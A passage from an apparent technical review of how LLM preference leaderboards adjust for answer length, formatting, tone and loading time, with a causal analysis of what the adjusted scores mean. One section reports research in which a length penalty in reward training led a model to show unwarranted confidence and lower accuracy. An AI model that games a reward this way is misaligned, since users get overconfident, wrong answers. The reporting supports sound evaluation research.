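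Arena also calculated win rates by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones (54%) and negative ones (65%), so a preference for cheerfulness can't alone explain the results. Arena's likely explanation is that some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that does it properly. Because these users asked for a harsh tone, a regression that subtracts the effect of tone also subtracts part of how well the model did the task. The prompt therefore confounds tone and preference, as it did length and preference.

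Style control began as an optional view. It became the default on Arena's leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can now run the same kind of regression, because *Arena-Rank*, the software that the site released when it was called LMArena, includes the extension for style features.

Arena does not apply style control by default to every leaderboard. On 26 August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the team found that style had different effects on search, where models look things up on the web before answering. It returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while it studied the matter, and the changelog lists no reversal up to October 2026. Comparing a model's ranks on the text and search leaderboards therefore means comparing an adjusted result with an unadjusted one. The decision also suggests that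 a length coefficient describes voters in one setting and may not apply in another. Arena has continued to add similar terms to the regression for other purposes, such as correcting for prior conversation.

### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, describes a similar leaderboard in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users of the leaderboard's chat application talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally shows them a second model's answer beside the first and prompts them to choose the one they prefer.

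The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right-hand one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures don't add up to 100% because users can also call a tie. If the two sides are interchangeable, about 13% of comparisons with a gap that large must have ended in a tie. The figures are raw win rates, so they don't measure the effect of length alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the longest answers and ranked first before any adjustment, so part of the 67% may reflect its ability.

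Scale AI's regression uses the raw difference in token counts, while Arena's uses the relative difference. In Scale AI's regression, a 20-token gap therefore counts the same between answers of 500 and 520 tokens as between answers of 20 and 40. Each extra token changes the log-odds by the same amount, with no ceiling on the total effect. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for Markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned plain text that looked worse in the chat window. With all the controls applied, o3 was 9th again.

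Loading time is the most unusual feature in this regression. Both answers appear on screen as the models write them, so users can see which one takes longer. Scale AI found that preference rose with loading time, even after controlling for length and formatting. The model scores already account for any constant difference in speed between models, so this association comes from variation in speed among comparisons of the same models.

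Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign that the model is thinking more deeply. It also accepts that unobserved confounders could explain the result. One possible confounder is the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. Reasoning for longer on a particular question may both delay the answer and improve it.

Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. This correction removes a bias if users favored answers because they took longer, but it penalizes the model for giving better answers if the extra reasoning helped. In direct comparisons between Claude models with and without extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on harder prompts but had little advantage on easier ones, so at least some of the extra time probably improved the answers.

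### New estimates in 2026

Compar:IA, a chatbot arena backed by the French government, provides a much larger test with published intervals. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They dropped ties and measured only the text on screen when the user voted. Their main regression uses the 127,092 comparisons with complete data and has thirteen features, including length, formatting, readability and vocabulary variety.

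In this regression, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length had 8.3% higher odds of winning (95% interval 5.7% to 10.6%), and one that far ahead on bold text had 11.0% higher odds (8.8% to 13.6%). LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to 28% higher odds, but the two length estimates are not directly comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw difference in tokens and included many more features, which could account for some of the effect otherwise attributed to length.

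The estimates for Compar:IA shrank as more features were added to the regression, much as they had in LMSYS's data. Bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and 11.0% higher odds once length and language were added. The estimate for lists fell from 16.8% when they were the only feature to 6.6% alongside other formatting, and to a statistically insignificant 1.7% in the full regression. Length had the largest coefficient when it was first added to the formatting features, but that coefficient shrank substantially once the language features were included. Part of that drop is an artefact, because one of the language features, the share of different words in an answer, falls automatically as an answer gets longer. Even so, the length coefficient depends heavily on which other features the analyst chooses to measure.

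The association between length and winning also depends on how long the answers are. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the data, a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. A regression on raw token differences averages over these two groups. Arena's relative measure partly accounts for the difference, since 20 extra tokens count for more when both answers are short. The association with bold text also varied. In the full regression, bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the user voted after one message and 3.1% higher odds in longer conversations. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so this does not show that a longer exchange makes people care less about bold text.

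Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that finding the adjusted order more plausible, as many people would, only compares the ranking with prior expectations. They looked for independent support in benchmarks that do not depend on votes. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The intervals for both changes in correlation include zero.

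The benchmark comparison therefore shows no sign that the adjustment made the ranking reflect capability better, although 38 models are too few to rule out a small improvement. Even a perfect adjustment might not raise the correlation, because people may prefer an answer for its tact or clarity, which capability tests do not measure. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

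RSI Arena gives a smaller but more directly comparable set of estimates. Huang and colleagues had ten AI systems each train a chat model from the same base model, without human help. Visitors to a conference and a website compared these models and NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model blind. Each AI system then received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. The regression used Arena's four features and relative measure, with 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second.

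| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round (95% interval) | RSI Arena, second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

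Arena's length coefficient lies within both intervals, but only barely in the second round. Its list coefficient lies below both intervals, so these voters, or these models, differed from Arena's in how lists were associated with winning. The first-round interval for length includes zero, although the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. With fewer than 800 votes and features that tend to occur together, the regression could not precisely estimate how much of that advantage to attribute to length.

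Style control changed the result at the top. In the first round, NVIDIA's model led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 1,182 points to 1,161, and after the adjustment they were level at 1,094 and 1,095. But across the ten models, style control only lowered the correlation between median answer length and rating from 0.78 to 0.72. The adjustment removes just the part of this correlation that the regression attributes to style, so a strong correlation can remain if the models with longer answers were also better or if the correction was too small.

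The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash shows how hard it is to tell whether a higher rating reflects better answers or an insufficient correction for length. In the first round, its median answer was 61 tokens long, and it was 207 points behind NVIDIA's model even after style control. By the second round, its median had grown to 508 tokens and the adjusted gap had narrowed to 35 points. If the adjustment fully removed the effect of length, the longer answers could close the gap only by being better in some other way. They may have been better, because a 500-token answer can include explanations that a 61-token answer must leave out, and the extra training may have improved the model in other respects. But if the first-round correction for length was too small, that would also have produced part of the gain. Another model gained 98 points with almost no change in its median length, so ratings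 could also rise without longer answers.

### What developers do with an adjusted score

If style control stops longer answers from raising a model's score, developers may look for other ways to please voters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language model training, where a reward model scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement and the language model learns to score higher.

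Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with and without a penalty for each token it wrote. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Some of the change may occur simply because caveats take up words, and a model trained to be brief may drop them first.

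Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Subtracting a length term from a reward leaves the reward's dependence on other features intact, so training can still exploit them. The usual checks do not reveal the problem because researchers test a correction on a fixed set of answers, while the trained model writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on the fixed set, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

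Their experiments concern reward models, and nobody has shown the same effect on a public leaderboard. The conditions for it exist on Arena, though, because the four-feature version of style control leaves out tone and emojis, and Arena's analysis found that voters favoured a positive tone. The cheerful models that fell in the rankings when Arena controlled for sentiment were on the site before style control became the default in May 2025. The new default therefore cannot explain their tone, but it gave later developers no reason to avoid a similar one.

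Adding tone to the regression would prevent developers from raising a model's score through tone, but they could still raise it in other ways, such as through unwarranted confidence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different models against a corrected reward, then reporting how their length, confidence and flattery change along with their correctness. A leaderboard cannot run that test in advance because its coefficients come from votes on existing models.

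## Which causal question the adjustment asks

A regression with a length term produces an adjusted score from any set of votes. The score has a causal meaning only if its users can say which change to the answers it describes and whose verdict it predicts. The leaderboards AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard-Auto use similar regressions, but their developers interpret the results differently.

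### Three stated aims

Dubois and colleagues want to know what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In this hypothetical, the baseline's answers stay as they are, and the evaluated model's answers change in length but keep the headers, bold text and tone the model would give them.

Arena's explanation of style control is vaguer. Arena hoped that adding length and formatting to the regression would make a model's score reflect its "intrinsic ability". But ability is not a preference between two answers, and the post describes no change to the answers that would reveal it. Arena also wanted to find how much of a model's score is due to substance and how much to style, which means splitting up the total effect. The post says that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. The choice of confounders affects what the scores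 mean. When Arena added tone and emojis to the regression in 2025, the resulting scores measured something different from scores adjusted for length and formatting alone, even if both are called ability.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena on which a model judge compares each model with GPT-4-0314. Li and colleagues present their style control as answering the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

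| | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined change | The model's answers take on the baseline's lengths | Not stated | All models adopt one style |
| Features in the adjustment | Length | Length and numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists | Length and density of headers, bold phrases and lists |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | Visitors to the site | GPT-4 Turbo by default |
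| Result | A win rate | A score for "intrinsic ability" | A win rate |

These are different estimands, so one model can have several correct adjusted scores. In the rice example, Model B wins 60% of the time when both models write 30 words. Suppose Model B also puts its key phrases in bold and the judge likes that. Without the bold, Model B might win only 56% at the same length. If both models instead wrote 150 words, Model A would have room for the warning about warm rice, and Model B might win only 52%.

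As the last of these invented figures shows, all three accounts refer to "the same length" or "the same style" without specifying which length or style. The regressions set the difference in length or style between two answers to zero, so they predict the same result for two 30-word answers as for two 150-word answers. That is correct only if the models' relative strengths do not depend on how long the answers are.

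### What the raw win rate identifies

The raw win rate has a causal meaning that requires no assumption about length. Write Y(a, b) for the verdict a judge would give if models *a* and *b* answered a certain prompt, with 1 for a win by *a* and 0 for a loss. Every prompt has such a value for every pair of models, although a visitor to Arena sees the answers of only one pair. If the site draws the pair without regard to the prompt or the person who wrote it, then

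average verdict in battles where the site drew *a* and *b* = average of Y(a, b) over all battles.

The left-hand side is the raw win rate. The right-hand side is the rate at which *a* would win if *a* and *b* both answered everyone's prompts. Subtracting 50% from it gives the total effect of replacing *b* with *a*. Length does not appear because the length of *a*'s answers is a consequence of using *a*.

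The random draw is essential because the raw win rate could otherwise be biased. Suppose Model A beats Model B on 40% of coding prompts and 60% of non-coding prompts, and users submit equal numbers of each. Model A's true win rate is 50%. If the site drew this pair mainly for non-coding prompts, so that they made up four fifths of the pair's battles, the raw win rate would be 56%.

Every model in AlpacaEval answers the same 805 instructions, so no random draw is needed. The raw win rate minus 50 is the total effect on those instructions with the judge used. The effect may differ on other prompts.

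Arena's win rates count only the votes of users who choose to vote after seeing the answers. Suppose users would prefer Model A in half of its battles with Model B. If those who prefer Model A vote 80% of the time and those who prefer Model B vote 60% of the time, Model A's recorded win rate will be 40/(40 + 30), or 57%. Length can bias even a raw win rate in this way, for example if Model B's answers are so long that some readers who would prefer them give up before voting.

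Arena also shows some models more often than others. This doesn't bias the win rate for any single pair, as long as the frequencies don't depend on the prompt, but it can affect a score that summarizes many pairs. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results, and the best-fitting scores depend on how much weight each pair gets. Arena handles the uneven sampling by reweighting the regression, so it chooses these weights deliberately.

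The mix of prompts also changes over time. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start in the middle of an existing chat. These battles have longer queries and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction following. A model that joins the leaderboard after such a change is tested on different prompts than earlier models were, so the random draw alone no longer makes their results comparable.

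### Length comes after the choice of model

Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, distinguish confounders, which come before the exposure, from mediators, which come after it. On a leaderboard, the exposure is the choice of model, which is set by the site or benchmark before any answer exists. The answer's length cannot have influenced that choice, so length is a mediator of the model's effect.

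Length does not confound a comparison between two models that the site drew at random, although Arena gives response length as an example of a confounding variable. Li and colleagues also write of the "potential confounding effects of response style". Confounding is a problem for the separate question of whether extra length makes an answer more likely to win, because the prompt and the answer's quality affect both its length and its chance of winning.

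Whether length is treated as a confounder or a mediator affects how people read the unadjusted leaderboard. Adjusting for a confounder can correct the bias that omitting it causes in the estimate of the total effect, but omitting a mediator causes no such bias. If length is a mediator, a raw ranking with wordy models at the top may accurately reflect what judges prefer, and the adjusted ranking is an answer to a different question, not a correction. Schuler and colleagues point out that statistical analysis generally cannot tell a mediator from a confounder, so researchers have to decide which role length plays from what they know about how the data arose.

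In May 2026, Arena introduced a correction for something that is fixed before the models answer. Since March, it had been turning 10% of its ordinary chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models, with the user's earlier conversation kept in place. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organization as the model in the earlier turns, so it added an indicator for this to the Bradley-Terry regression. It added another for a tendency to favour the left-hand answer in these battles.

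The organization behind the earlier turns is known before the site draws the two models. Schuler and colleagues would call it a moderator, a variable that changes the size of an effect without lying on the path from cause to outcome. The new indicator records whether the model drawn matches that organization. Its value is set before either model answers, so the quality of the new answer can't affect it. Holding the indicator fixed avoids the collider problem that arises with length, where a short answer from a wordy model is unlikely to be a typical one. Because the draw is random, a model from a popular organization will appear both in conversations that its own organization's models began and in conversations that other organizations' models began.

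The correction still involves a judgement about what to remove. Users chose the model they were talking to in the earlier turns. A related model's advantage may arise because it continues the conversation more smoothly, or because people who choose, say, Anthropic's models like how those models answer. In the second case, the correction removes the voters' real preference.

### Controlled and natural direct effects

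Dubois and colleagues use their regression to estimate the controlled direct effect of replacing the baseline with the evaluated model at a length gap of zero. They cite VanderWeele's *Controlled direct and mediated effects* (2011) for this quantity. The baseline scores 50% against itself, so the length-controlled win rate minus 50 estimates the effect. For the gpt4 entry in the March 2024 leaderboard, the estimate is 38.1 − 50 = −11.9 points, compared with a total effect of −26.4 points.

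Controlled direct effects are most useful when someone is going to fix the mediator. Schuler and colleagues describe a campaign to prevent childhood burns, which works partly by persuading parents to turn down their water heaters. A city ordinance will soon cap the temperature at 120°F. Officials who want to know whether the campaign will still be worth running need its controlled direct effect with heaters at that temperature. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a product that displays answers in a box with room for 50 words. AlpacaEval's comparison is different because the target length for each instruction is just the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answer.

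A target that varies in this way is closer to a **natural direct effect**, which is the effect of changing the exposure while each individual's mediator stays at the value it would have had under the comparison condition. Suppose the baseline answers a yes-or-no question in five words and a request for a full guide in 800. The natural direct effect compares the models at five words on the question and at 800 on the guide. A controlled direct effect with length held at 150 words would compare them at 150 words on both.

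In medicine, natural direct effects are controversial because they require the same patient to be both treated and untreated at once. Researchers would have to know what value the patient's mediator would have had without the treatment, then observe the patient's outcome with the treatment and that mediator value. Schuler and colleagues note that no experiment can test such effects, and Naimi et al. (2014) suggest that controlled direct effects may be more useful for public health questions.

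Prompts are easier to work with than patients, because two models can answer the same prompt. The baseline's answer length is recorded for all 805 instructions, and a researcher could ask another model to match it. The controlled and natural direct effects also coincide on AlpacaEval. The baseline's length gap with itself is zero on every instruction, so holding the gap at zero is the same as holding it at the baseline's natural value. The total effect can therefore be split. If the regression were correct, 11.9 points of gpt4's 26.4-point deficit would remain at equal length, and the other 14.5 would come from its shorter answers.

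The same reasoning works for any single pair of models on Chatbot Arena, with one as the reference. It does not produce a ranking of all the models, because each pair would have its own reference lengths. A ranking needs a common standard, such as the shared style Li and colleagues imagine, and someone would have to specify that style.

*The CAUSALMED Procedure*, SAS's manual for a statistics program, lists four conditions for estimating direct effects. In the table, *controlled* and *natural* refer to the two kinds of direct effect.

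| Condition | Required for | On a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured common cause of the choice of model and the preference | Controlled and natural | Holds if models are drawn at random or answer every prompt |
| No unmeasured common cause of length and preference | Controlled and natural | Doubtful, because unmeasured quality may affect both |
| No unmeasured common cause of the choice of model and length | Natural only | Holds for the same reason as the first |
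| No common cause of length and preference that the choice of model affects | Natural only | Fails if some models give better answers and quality affects length |

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, also requires only the first two conditions for a controlled direct effect. AlpacaEval does not need the other two even for the natural direct effect, because the baseline's natural gap is known to be zero. The main remaining difficulty is the common causes of length and preference. Randomizing the choice of model does not help, because it does not randomize length. When the condition on common causes fails, data may still narrow the controlled direct effect to a range, and VanderWeele's paper derives such bounds.

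Measuring quality would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers graded every answer for correctness and added the grade to the regression. Length and preference would then have one fewer unmeasured common cause, but the regression would compare models at equal correctness as well as equal length. A model would no longer get credit for being right more often, which is one of the main things a leaderboard should reward. Schuler and colleagues warn more generally that treating a variable the exposure affects as an ordinary confounder biases the estimate of the direct effect. To avoid this bias, researchers would need to use the grade when estimating the effect of length but leave it out when comparing the models.

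*Applied causal inference methods for sequential mediators* adds two conditions unrelated to confounding. Positivity, or overlap, requires each model to produce some answers at the lengths being compared. Consistency requires the outcome when the mediator is set to a value to equal the outcome observed when the mediator takes that value without intervention.

### Several ways to make answers equally long

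Consistency is plausible for water heaters. Water at 120°F poses the same burn risk to a child whether an ordinance or a leaflet led a parent to turn the dial. Consistency is less plausible for the length of an answer, because nobody can change the length without changing the text.

There are several ways to bring Model B's 150-word answer about rice down to Model A's 30 words:

- **Truncation** keeps the first 30 words. The answer may stop in the middle of a sentence and lose the warning about warm rice, and Model B might win only 35% of the time.
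- **Rewriting** lets an editor keep the warning and drop the paragraph about the freezer. Model B might win 70%.
- **Instruction** means asking Model B for a 30-word answer in the first place. It might leave out some of its advice to make room for the warning, and win 60%.

One could also lengthen Model A's answer to 150 words. Padding it with repetition might make it worse, while asking Model A for more detail might prompt it to mention the warning. All these methods produce two answers of the same length, but the invented win rates differ because each method changes the content differently. Requiring "the same length" does not determine which method to use.

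A regression estimates what would happen at a length gap of zero without making any of these changes. It compares a model's long answers with its short ones, usually written in response to different prompts. The estimate may match the result of one change and not another. Soumik found that judges who liked padded answers also strongly preferred complete answers to truncated ones, so at least some of these changes should give different results in practice.

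Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They ran Gemini 1.5 Flash on Arena-Hard-Auto with several system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request.

| System prompt | Average length (tokens) | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 729 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Use as much Markdown as possible | 793 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Be chatty | 808 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
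| Never use Markdown | 574 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

The Markdown and chatty versions wrote answers of almost the same average length, but their raw scores differed by 6.3 points. Li and colleagues do not give intervals for these versions, but the intervals for other models on the benchmark extend about 2 to 3 points on either side, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. An average length of about 800 tokens therefore doesn't determine a model's score, which also depends on what the instruction makes the model write. With style control, the difference grew to 7.8 points.

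Llama 3.1 70B gave a different result. Its standard, Markdown and chatty versions averaged between 601 and 623 tokens, and their raw scores were within 0.6 points of one another. After style control, the standard version scored 41.7, the chatty version 39.5 and the Markdown version 34.9. The extra Markdown had barely changed the raw score, yet the adjustment lowered the Markdown version's score by 10 points. The scores fit two explanations. The instruction may have made the content worse while the formatting made up for it, in which case the adjustment correctly showed the loss. Or the adjustment may have penalized this model for a benefit it never received.

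These results also make "intrinsic ability" hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Flash's adjusted score ranged from 61.5 to 75.5 even though its weights didn't change. The score measures a model together with its instructions, and instructions can change the substance of an answer as well as its style.

### What randomizing components would identify

Arena uses a different method, called causal tracing, for its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026. The leaderboard covers agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks such as writing software. An agent's parts include an orchestrator (the main model, which decides which tools to call), the tools, a system prompt and the surrounding software. Arena says it draws these parts at random for each session and measures outcomes such as whether the user marks the task as a success.

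The effect of a component is the average outcome if every session used it, minus the average outcome if each session's option were drawn from a fixed baseline distribution, usually one that gives every option the same probability. Suppose three orchestrators succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions. The baseline average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If the site drew the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, the plain average over sessions would be 64%. Arena corrects for the uneven draw by weighting sessions according to the probability of their components.

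Because the draw is random, the difference in outcomes can be interpreted as causal without any assumption about unmeasured quality. Arena notes that some models take more steps per turn and that some lead users to spend more turns before they are satisfied. These are consequences of the choice of model, and the method does not adjust for them, so the difference is a total effect.

Even with a random draw, a badly chosen outcome can spoil the comparison. One of Arena's original measures was how quickly a model recovered from a command-line error, which only covered sessions with an error. A careful model makes errors mainly on difficult tasks, so this measure would have compared its recoveries on those tasks with a careless model's on easy ones. On 12 October 2026, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, partly because a model with no failures had been getting no credit.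 Comparing two chatbots only on answers of equal length loses the benefit of a random draw in the same way.

At launch, Agent Arena evaluated only orchestrators, but Arena planned to randomize other components too, including the system prompt. Randomization could also address the question behind style control. In 2024, Arena called its style analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Arena acknowledged that its 2025 work on tone was still observational.

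In such a trial, the site could add a limit of 100 or 300 words to the system prompt at random, independently of the two models it draws. Comparing the models under the same limit would then estimate a controlled direct effect, with the limit held fixed. Unmeasured quality could not bias the result, because neither the prompt nor the model would affect which limit applied. The trial would also specify how the answers become shorter. However, it would equalize the instruction but not the length, since one model might keep to 100 words while another wrote 140.

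## What must be assumed about length and unmeasured quality

A randomly assigned word limit would be unrelated to how good an answer was going to be. Existing leaderboards assign no such limit, so the same cause may make an answer both longer and better. The adjusted scores of AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have a causal meaning only if the regressions account for every such cause.

The central assumption is that, for a given model and prompt, nothing unmeasured affects both the length of the answer and the judge's preference. Write Y(m, d) for the verdict the judge would give if model *m*'s answer were *d* units longer than its opponent's, and D for the actual length difference. The assumption is then

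Y(m, d) is independent of D, given the model *m* and the prompt.

If one model answers the same question a hundred times, some answers will be longer than others because language models pick their words partly at random. Under the assumption, the longer answers would do no better than the shorter ones if someone could make them all the same length without changing anything else.

### Answers that show their working

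LMSYS gave a counterexample when it introduced style control. It named chain-of-thought explanations, in which a model works through a reasoning question step by step before stating the result, as a possible unobserved confounder that raises both length and quality. The steps make the response longer, and they can also make the result more likely to be right.

Suppose a model solves 80% of problems when it writes out its steps and 50% when it doesn't, while its opponent solves 50%. The judge checks only the final answer and tosses a coin if both models are right or both are wrong. The model then wins 65% of comparisons with its long answers and 50% with its short ones. A regression on these verdicts would produce a positive length coefficient, although the judge ignored length.

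Arena repeated the warning in 2025 when it added tone to the regression, because positive answers may also tend to be better. Yet in the same post, Arena describes the regression as isolating each model's "intrinsic quality" from its style. The regression can do this only if positive answers are no better than others in ways it leaves out.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove the influence of length from reward models, makes a similar concession. It acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that people usually rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some users explicitly ask for long answers.

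Confounding can also come from the user. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), users' unstated aims influence both the questions they ask and the feedback they give. A student who wants to understand a proof may ask for every step, then vote for the answer that includes them all. Comparing answers to the same prompt would prevent this confounding, because the student's aim can affect the model only through the prompt. But Arena's regression has no term for the prompt, so votes like the student's help determine a length coefficient that applies to everybody.

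### What the length coefficient contains

A short derivation shows what goes wrong when the assumption fails. Let the log-odds that a model beats its opponent be

log-odds = λD + κΔQ,

where D is the length difference, in standard deviations, and ΔQ is the difference in unmeasured quality. The number λ (lambda) describes how much the judge likes length as such, and κ (kappa) describes how strongly the judge responds to quality. Now let quality vary with length:

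ΔQ = q + bD + noise.

Here *q* is the quality gap between answers of equal length, and *b* is the change in quality that comes with each extra unit of length. *b* is zero if the extra words are padding, positive if they tend to contain useful points, and negative if the model rambles on questions it can't answer. The noise is the variation in quality that is unrelated to length.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

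log-odds = κq + (λ + κb)D + κ × noise.

The regression uses the verdicts and the lengths but no measure of quality, so its length coefficient estimates λ + κb and its adjusted score estimates κq. Because λ and κb both multiply D, the verdicts can identify only their sum. A length coefficient of 0.5 could come from a judge that favors longer answers even though the extra length adds no quality (λ = 0.5, κb = 0), or from a judge that is indifferent to length itself but prefers longer answers because they are better (λ = 0, κb = 0.5).

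If longer answers also tend to be better in ways nobody has measured, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of quality. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In LMSYS's data, the coefficient for lists included some of the effect of length until the regression included length. Researchers cannot check the length coefficient in the same way, because nobody has recorded the quality of each answer. Scale AI's coefficient for loading time is similarly ambiguous, since a slow answer may also be better reasoned.

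Researchers sometimes read the coefficient as if *b* were zero. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) studied MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions on which GPT-4 judged the answers. They estimated a length coefficient of 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268), or about 18% higher odds of winning for each standard deviation of extra length, and concluded that the judge prefers longer answers "irrespective of content quality". But their regression gives each model a single ability and includes no measure of the quality of individual answers, so the coefficient would be just as large if GPT-4 had preferred the longer answers for their content.

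### Two worlds with identical votes

Suppose a model's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, and the regression gives a length coefficient of 0.5 and log-odds of winning of −0.2 at equal length. At the average length difference, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, so the raw win rate is about 57%. The adjusted win rate is 45%, which puts the model behind its opponent instead of ahead.

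These numbers leave out the noise term. In a logistic regression, noise in quality would pull both estimates towards zero, by about 14% if it had a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. The noise would not help to separate λ from κb.

The last row of the table gives the win rate if the judge responded only to quality and read the answers as the models wrote them. The log-odds of that win rate are κq + κb, because the average length difference is 1.

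| | Length is pure bias | Length is all content | Half and half | Longer answers are worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's taste for length, λ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Content that comes with length, κb | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Length coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raw win rate | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Adjusted win rate | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Win rate on quality alone | 45% | 57% | 51% | 38% |

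If the judge's preference for length is pure bias, the adjusted rate equals the win rate on quality alone. If that preference entirely reflects better content, the raw rate is correct and the adjustment wrongly removes 12 points. The true rate can also fall outside these two figures, as the last column shows. When longer answers are worse, the judge's preference for length offsets part of the model's lower quality, and even the adjusted rate is too high.

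Whether 45% is a mistake in the "all content" world also depends on how the answers would be shortened. If an editor cut words but kept every useful point, the model would still win 57% of the time. A strict word limit might force the model to drop points at the rate *b*, and then 45% would be the correct prediction. People who use the adjusted ranking to measure substance need the 57% figure, because the model did supply the extra content.

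As a measure of quality alone, the adjusted log-odds have an error of −κb times the average length difference. Two models that write equally long answers on average can therefore be compared safely even if *b* is large. The risk is greatest for the models that the adjustment moves furthest. In the earlier Arena example, style control took 72 points from a model that had led by 50. If half of the length coefficient reflected content, the proper deduction would be 36 points, and the model would still lead by 14. A later section covers sensitivity analysis, which repeats such calculations for a range of assumptions.

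### Why more votes do not help

Data identify a quantity if only one value of it is consistent with both the data and the stated assumptions. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of identification in which a model judge favours long answers and no unbiased human labels are available. Collecting more verdicts from this judge gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Collecting more votes would also fail to distinguish the two worlds above, because both would produce the same votes.

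Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a stricter version of this result in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* In their Bradley-Terry regression, every answer, not just every model, has its own quality score, along with a fixed style feature, such as whether it is elaborate or terse. Suppose an elaborate answer has a quality of 1.5, a terse one has a quality of 1, and the style coefficient is zero. The elaborate answer leads by 0.5. It would lead by the same amount if both answers had a quality of 1 and the style coefficient were 0.5. Xu and colleagues show that the quality scores and the style coefficient can always be adjusted together in this way, across all answers at once, without changing the predicted probability of any verdict.

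In a test on 48 sets of verdicts from four open models acting as judges, the regression fit the verdicts equally well, to four decimal places, at every value of the style coefficient tried, because it could adjust the quality scores to compensate. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold made no difference.

Software will still report a coefficient here, because analysts usually add a penalty or a prior that favours small values. Xu and colleagues show that this choice amounts to assuming that quality is uncorrelated with the style feature. Any part of an answer's apparent quality that varies with style then counts mostly as bias. They call it a category error to report the result as "debiased quality", because it reflects an assumption the analyst made before seeing the data.

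AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena avoid this problem by giving each model one score for all its answers. A model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt while its score stays the same, so the votes determine a length coefficient. But this requires assuming that a model's quality doesn't rise or fall with the length of its answers. If the regressions allowed each answer its own quality, Xu and colleagues' result would apply to them too.

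Comparisons between judges are easier to justify. If two judges evaluate the same answers and respond to quality in the same way, κb is the same for both, and subtracting one length coefficient from the other cancels it. The difference could show that a model judge favors longer answers more than people do, but not how much either favors them. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen model judges and interpreted their coefficients only relative to one another.

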